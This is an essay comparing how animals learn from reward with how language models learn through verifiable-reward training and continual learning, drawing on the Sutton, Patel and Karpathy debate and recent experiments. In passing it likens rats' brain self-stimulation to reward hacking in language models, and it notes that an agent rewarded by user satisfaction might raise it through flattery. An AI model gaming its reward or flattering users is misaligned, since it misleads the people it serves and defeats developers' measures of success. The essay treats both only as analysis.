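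The bees may not have copied the demonstrators' movements, since a bee that followed another to the right part of the box could have worked out the rest. Chimpanzees are also selective about what they copy. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed them how to get food from a box, including some actions that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the chimpanzees could see which actions were useless, they mostly skipped them. Young children copied them anyway. Learning from others is common in animals, but close imitation is less common and varies between species.

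### Where the reward comes from

In an animal experiment, the researcher supplies the juice, but the animal's brain determines how rewarding it is. Schultz and colleagues point out that the value of a stimulus depends on the animal's internal state. Burke and colleagues restricted their mice's water so that a drop of sugar water would be rewarding enough for them to learn from. Garcia and Koelling's rats came to avoid a sweet taste that rats normally like, although the water itself hadn't changed.

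Evolution plausibly shaped this scoring. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated creatures that learned by reinforcement during their lives. They measured a creature's fitness only by how much it ate, and tried many reward functions to see which led to the most eating. In one experiment, boxes held food only during the second half of life. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, because creatures that had practised on empty boxes were ready when the food appeared. A drive to play with objects can therefore help an animal survive without the animal knowing it. The simulation shows that such drives could evolve, but it doesn't establish that they did in any particular animal.

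Evolution also supplies part of what an animal would otherwise have to learn. Zador (2019) notes in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring specified by the genome, rather than from clever learning methods. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list every connection in a brain, so it must contain compact rules for building one. Mice combine inherited and learned knowledge when they choose an escape route. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice learned the layout of a new arena by exploring it, but they didn't have to learn that a short route to shelter is better than a long one.

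Evolved drives are imperfect proxies for survival and reproduction, much as a test suite is an imperfect proxy for good code. Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Biologists call such an exaggerated trigger a supernormal stimulus. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male jewel beetles in Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like the females but much larger. The beetles' preference had worked well while nothing else around them looked brown and shiny like a female.

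Animals can also get the reward signal without any of the events it evolved to track. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong the effects of dopamine. Rats with an electrode in the right part of the brain will press a bar to stimulate it, and Schultz and colleagues report that they often choose this over food and sex. This closely resembles reward hacking in a language model, so animals have the same problem with their built-in reward that developers have with rubrics and judges. However, animals have many drives that can check one another, such as hunger, pain and fatigue, and evolution has had a very long time to correct the worst failures in the environments where they live.

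### Animals and RLVR compared

Animals and language models also differ in when they learn. An animal has no separate training phase. When Qian and colleagues stopped the unannounced rewards, their mice quickly went back to licking after the original odour, and adjusted again when all rewards stopped. Such lasting learning during normal use is called continual learning. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before release, so using the model doesn't change them.

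In the table, "measured" means experiments recorded the result, "design" means developers build the feature into ordinary RLVR, and "interpretation" means the entry depends on a theory or an analogy.

| | Animals | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | The same event can be worth more or less depending on the animal's state (measured). Evolution shaped the drives that set its value (interpretation). | A verifier that people choose or write (design) |
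| Frequency of feedback | Dopamine responds to cues and new stimuli as well as to rewards (measured). These responses are prediction errors (interpretation). | One score at the end of each attempt (design) |
| Credit assignment | Rats connect illness with taste, and shock with sights and sounds (measured). Animals pass errors back step by step, or look back from each reward (interpretation). | GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score (design). Useful steps stand out only over many attempts (interpretation). |
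| Prior structure | Some behaviour appears with little or no practice (measured). Most of it comes from wiring that the genome specifies (interpretation). | Pretraining on text (design). Models that never succeed at a task beforehand seldom learn it from outcome rewards alone (measured). |
| Exploration | Rats and mice learn about mazes before finding any food (measured). Novelty is its own reward (interpretation). | Random sampling from the model (design). The variety of solutions often shrinks during training (measured). |
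| Learning during use | Mice adjust when the pattern of rewards changes (measured). | The weights normally stay fixed after release (design). |

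## Arguments and machine experiments on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, thinks language models differ so much from animals that researchers should start from something else. He made the case in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief counts as knowledge only if the learner can test it against something that settles whether it is true. Sutton calls this ground truth.
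2. Imitating text provides no such test, because a language model learns what a person would say and not what would happen.
3. An action is right or wrong only in relation to a goal, and a model that predicts text has none.
4. Animals learn by predicting events and by trial and error. They don't get examples of the correct action to copy.
5. A language model is therefore a poor starting point, even for a system that will later learn from experience.

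### Predicting text and predicting events

Someone who believes a shop is open can walk there and find out. In Sutton's view, a language model has no comparable way to check its replies in a conversation. It gets no feedback on what the right reply was, and it doesn't change if the other person responds unexpectedly.

Patel answered that models trained on next-token prediction already make predictions and learn from surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should output, not what the world will do in response.

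The line between the two is less clear than that, because a lot of text records events. In a log where a programmer types a command and the computer prints an error, the tokens after the command are the computer's response. To predict them well, a model has to learn something about what commands do. Pretraining can therefore teach the consequences of actions that other people took and recorded, but it doesn't let the model try a different action and see the result.

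Sutton's point about use after release is stronger, since developers normally stop updating a model's weights once they release it. Patel's counterexample was a model that drops a wrong approach halfway through a mathematics problem and tries another. The model does adjust to something unexpected, but the adjustment lasts only while the text is available to it.

### Whether a verifier supplies a goal

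Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Predicting the next token isn't a goal in this sense, he says, because it doesn't influence anything. That is a reasonable description of pretraining, but RLVR adds a goal, because the verifier defines success and training makes success more likely. Patel says the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting problems right.

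Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said mathematics is more like planning. The rules determine what follows from each step of a proof, so a system can work out the result of a long series of steps without observing anything. The empirical world, he said, "has to be learned". A new salesperson, for example, can't calculate how a particular client will react to a price rise.

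This reply changes the objection from a claim that RLVR lacks a goal to a claim that its goals so far are mostly in areas where the consequences of each step are already known. Programming only partly fits this description, because a programming language has fixed rules but a programmer often has to run unfamiliar software to find out how it behaves. A model that trains on the results of running code therefore gets some practice at learning from the outside world.

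In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation matters if it helps a model start learning from ground truth, whatever one calls the knowledge it provides. A model that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer on average once in $10^{50}$ attempts, so a verifier would have nothing to reward. In the controlled experiments, models that never succeeded at a task seldom learned it from outcome rewards, which supports Patel's argument. The experiments don't show that human text is the only way to get the first successes.

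### What animals start with

Sutton said that psychologists recognise no basic animal learning process called imitation, and that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to copy. Patel, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution, said that hunting a seal in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

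Part of the disagreement is about what counts as imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model gets the exact tokens it should have produced. But an animal watching another animal sees the movement and not the muscle commands behind it. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, says that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, agrees that animals don't learn by supervision in this strict sense.

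In the looser sense of learning from what others do, the finches and bumblebees described earlier are counterexamples. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a response to the interview, objects that Sutton's denial makes sense only to someone who already interprets everything through his theory of reinforcement learning.

Even the strict version doesn't imply Sutton's conclusion. Animals can't learn from examples of correct muscle commands because nobody can give them any. A model that outputs text has trillions of tokens of examples to learn from, and the fact that animals lack such examples is no reason to ignore them.

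Karpathy's main objection is that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to begin by moving its muscles at random. He thinks evolution had already produced most of this ability, and that much of what looks like learning in young animals is really maturation. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution." Pretraining gives billions of parameters a sensible starting point for reinforcement learning. He calls the resulting models "ghosts" instead of animals because they are imperfect copies of what people have written.

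Pretraining is only partly comparable to evolution. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, nearly 20 times as much as the human genome, so evolution can't have passed on detailed knowledge on the scale of pretraining. But it did pass on rules for how a brain learns. Pretraining gives a model a lot of knowledge, but it isn't clear that it also gives the model a way of learning more that is as good as the brain's.

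In his later interview with Patel, Karpathy also said that animals use reinforcement learning only for tasks such as motor skills, not for ones that require intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, though neither bases his view on an experiment. Mowshowitz finds that he predicts people, including himself, better when he assumes they learn intellectual tasks through reinforcement learning too.

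### Whether human knowledge gets in the way

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton observed that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, only for general methods that made better use of computing power to overtake them. His argument is historical, and he doesn't claim that human knowledge must hurt a system that later learns from experience. He suspects that people become attached to the approach that uses their knowledge and neglect the one that scales.

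The standard example is Go. AlphaGo started from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by playing itself and became stronger. Patel points out that AlphaGo was still better than any human player, so the human data hadn't limited it to human level. Karpathy doubts that the example applies more widely, because Go is a simple, closed environment. A program can play millions of games against itself in a perfectly accurate simulator, but nobody has such a simulator for running a hospital.

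By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they wanted. Their main complaint was that the model stops learning when people start using it, which is a much weaker claim than that a language model is the wrong place to start. However, Javed thinks developers couldn't simply apply the pair's new algorithms to an existing model, because the algorithms have to learn how to learn from the beginning.

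### Rewards from the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose agents that learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, act through sensors and software as well as text, and plan using their own predictions of what their actions will do. The agents' rewards would be "grounded", meaning they come from the effects of an action instead of an expert's opinion of it beforehand. A cook can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would depend on whether the people who ate the cake liked it.

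An agent that learns from experience can discover something an expert would have rejected. Silver and Sutton's evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. But Sutton later said that this kind of task is different from learning about the empirical world. AlphaProof shows how far a system can get with a reliable verifier, but it doesn't show that heart rates or sales figures would work as well as a proof checker.

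Someone also has to choose which measurements to reward and how much weight to give each. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent with the goal "improve my fitness" could use heart rate, sleep and step counts. Suppose one exercise plan adds 4,000 steps a day but reduces sleep by 40 minutes, while another adds 500 steps and 30 minutes of sleep. If the reward gives one point for every 1,000 steps and one for every half-hour of sleep, the first plan scores 2.7 and the second 1.5. If sleep counts three times as much, the first plan scores 0 and the second 3.5. The measurements are the same under both weightings, so they can't determine which weighting is right.

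Silver and Sutton anticipate this problem. In their proposal, a neural network would combine the measurements according to what the user wants, and the user's reported satisfaction would gradually correct the network. This is sensible, but it makes the user's satisfaction the final standard, and an agent might raise that with flattery as well as with good advice. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. It could still catch mistakes that a fixed reward would miss, for example when a user reports exhaustion while all the measurements improve.

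Grounded rewards can also take a long time to arrive. When Patel asked how an agent could learn from a start-up that pays off after ten years, Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, which rewards the agent immediately for anything that raises its estimated chance of success. If signing a first customer raises the estimate from 2% to 5%, the agent can learn from that 3-point increase the same day. But the agent needs a good estimate to begin with, and one start-up a decade provides very little data for making one. Karpathy isn't convinced and suspects people do something other than reinforcement learning here.

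Sutton says most of an agent's knowledge should come from observing what happens after each action, which gives it far more information than the reward alone. Researchers can test this idea on language models.

### Training on the consequences of actions

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the results of the models' own actions, without using any reward. They began with expert demonstrations of tasks such as shopping on a website. At each step of a demonstration, the model proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers carried these out and recorded what happened. For example, clicking the wrong button might bring up an error message.

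They used these records in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the result $s'$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, by minimising

$$-\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

This is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the model predicts the environment's response to its own action. The model then trained on the expert demonstrations as usual.

In the second method, the model compared the results of its own action and the expert's, explained in writing why the expert's action was better, and trained on the explanation and the expert's action together. For a shopper with a $20 budget, the model might write that a $30 red shirt is the right colour but too expensive, so the $15 blue one is the better choice.

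The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. (The figures for SearchQA measure overlap with the correct answer.)

| Task | Before training | Demonstrations only | Plus predicting results | Plus explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 25.0% | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 3.1% | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
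| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0% | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service tools) | 6.0% | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| SearchQA (answering by searching) | 21.0% | 41.0% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0% | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat training on demonstrations alone on all eight tasks and with all three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. On WebShop, the 8-billion-parameter model did better with its own experience and an eighth of the demonstrations than with all the demonstrations alone.

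A control experiment suggests that seeing the results of its own alternative actions helped the model. Its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0% when it explained the expert's actions without seeing those results, but rose to 58.2% when it based its explanations on them. Learning to predict results also raised the score on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld from 63.3% to 78.1%. On unfamiliar variations of the software-tool tasks, the same model gained only about 1 point from either method.

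These results support part of each side's case. Sutton is right that consequences can teach a model things that demonstrations leave out. But the model that learned them was a pretrained language model, and on most of the tasks it gained much more from imitating experts than from experience. The method also depends on the demonstrations, since every alternative action starts from a situation an expert had reached, and every explanation assumes that the expert was right.

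Training on experience also prepared the models for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO with the same settings from each starting point on WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA. Models that had trained on the results of their actions finished highest, and those that started GRPO without demonstrations finished lowest and trained unstably. One would expect the latter to struggle on WebShop, where the models started with success rates between 0% and 0.8%, so nearly every group of attempts would have contained only failures.

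### Training on written feedback

When a program crashes, the computer usually reports the line and the kind of error. Ordinary RLVR reduces that report to a reward of zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the report itself, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model writes an attempt, reads the feedback, and then recalculates how likely each token of the attempt should have been. Training moves the probabilities the model assigns without the feedback towards these revised ones.

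Suppose a model's program fails because it uses "less than" where it needs "less than or equal to". Before seeing the feedback, the model might have given the wrong symbol a probability of 70% and the right one 20%. After reading that the program fails on the last item of a list, it might give the wrong symbol 10% and the right one 85%. SDPO then makes a large correction at that symbol and almost none at the tokens where the two sets of probabilities agree, whereas GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the attempt. SDPO's credit assignment is therefore close to what Karpathy said was missing when he described how people review their work.

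Hübotter and colleagues report that SDPO also beats their baselines when the verifier gives only a score. In that case, SDPO uses successful attempts as feedback on failed ones, so it needs at least one success to learn from. With written feedback, the model can learn even when every attempt in a group fails, provided it can identify what went wrong.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a related method. The model answers, reads feedback and writes a second answer. Training then makes it more likely to give answers like the second one on its first try, so it no longer needs the feedback when people use it. If 1% of first answers are correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 7.7% of the time. If feedback raises the success rate of second answers to 20%, that figure rises to 83%, which gives the model far more successes to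 learn from.

How far this counts as learning from experience depends on where the feedback comes from. An error message comes from running the program, so it gives the model information about the world. A judge model's comments might reveal the solution, which would make the method closer to learning from a teacher. A judge can also make mistakes, which training would then build into the model's first answers.

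### Adapting within a context

Early experience and self-distillation both change the weights during a training phase. After release, a model can still adapt by using its context, the text it can process at one time. It can follow examples in a prompt, adjust after a failed step, or use notes from a previous session. Karpathy and Patel regard this as a form of learning. Sutton replies that the weights never change, and Javed adds that new context changes the state of a model but not the model itself.

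ARC-AGI-3 tests how well this kind of adaptation works. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the actions do and what the goal is. Humans can solve every environment. The best model scored 0.50% when the test launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported these results in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

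GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, while the lower score came from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models. The 37-point difference shows how much the score depends on what the harness keeps available for the model to read.

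Either score is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that a language model makes no changes when something unexpected happens. A system with fixed weights can evidently learn how an unfamiliar environment works while acting in it. The scores don't show whether it would do better the following week, because a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from a session unless the software saves it. A person who played the games would remember some of them without notes.

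Saved feedback can carry some of that learning over. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives agents with fixed weights access to a store built from feedback during use. Each model made four attempts at each of tasks 55 to 77 in the test set. With the store, Mistral Large's successes rose from 2 to 22 out of 92 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 13 to 19. These 23 tasks are only part of the test set, so the figures illustrate the effect but don't show its overall size.

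The store also seems to have helped the two models in different ways. With it, the number of tasks that Mistral Large solved at least once rose from 1 to 13. For Claude Sonnet 5, that number rose only from 8 to 9, so most of its gain came from solving the same tasks more consistently. But Claude Sonnet 5 also failed all four attempts with the store at two tasks that it had solved once each without the store.

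Sutton and Javed want more than this because of what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no training can prepare the agent for everything it will meet, so the agent has to keep adjusting to its own part of the world. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A note telling them to watch their feet wouldn't be enough, because the skill takes long practice, though a note may do just as well for facts such as a client's preferences.

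### Changing the weights during use

The obvious way to make learning last is to keep training the model on what happens during use. Patel says researchers have told him that the simplest version, fine-tuning on every token the model observes, doesn't work well. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages abilities the network already has. The same weights contribute to many of them, so an update that teaches a model one company's invoice format could make it worse at French.

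*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this by teaching models facts one after another, so that each new fact goes into weights that earlier facts have already changed. Whatever the training method, models answered new questions about a fact better after training on varied examples of it than after repeated training on the same examples. A model that could no longer give a fact sometimes still assigned it a higher probability than it would have without the earlier training. Forgetting can therefore resemble the losses in RLVR, where a model stops giving an answer that it still retains.

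Researchers have several ways to limit forgetting. Training only a low-rank addition to the weights changes the model less and tends to cause less forgetting. Rehearsal mixes old material into the new training. *CLaaS* (2026) applies rehearsal to agents that keep learning after release, by storing their experiences and training on them again. It also cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger, which would make the problem hardest for the most capable ones.

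Companies update models after release, but usually not after each conversation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes providers updating their models centrally, every few weeks to months. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a coding company that, as he understands it, collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the weights in one batch. A large batch reduces forgetting because no single example dominates the update. But everyone gets the same model, so a programmer who wants it to learn an unusual habit has to compete with, in Javed's words, "100,000 other people".

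Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. One is to give every weight its own learning rate and have the system learn those rates. If a weight that many abilities depend on has a rate of 0.0001 and a rarely used one has a rate of 0.1, the same gradient moves the second weight 1,000 times as far, so learning from a new example does little harm to older knowledge. The other is continual backpropagation, an algorithm that Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Ordinary training begins with random weights, which become less varied as training continues. Continual backpropagation keeps adding new units with random weights, and training then strengthens the useful ones.

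Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to combine these ideas, which Sutton hopes to do within a couple of years. His claim of a cure is a prediction about large systems that don't exist yet, and he has a commercial interest in it. Javed expects the new approach to perform worse than existing models at first, so weak early results wouldn't count strongly against it. A better early test would be whether a small system can learn from one user for months without losing its older skills, and whether it outperforms a model of the same size that keeps its weights fixed and takes notes.
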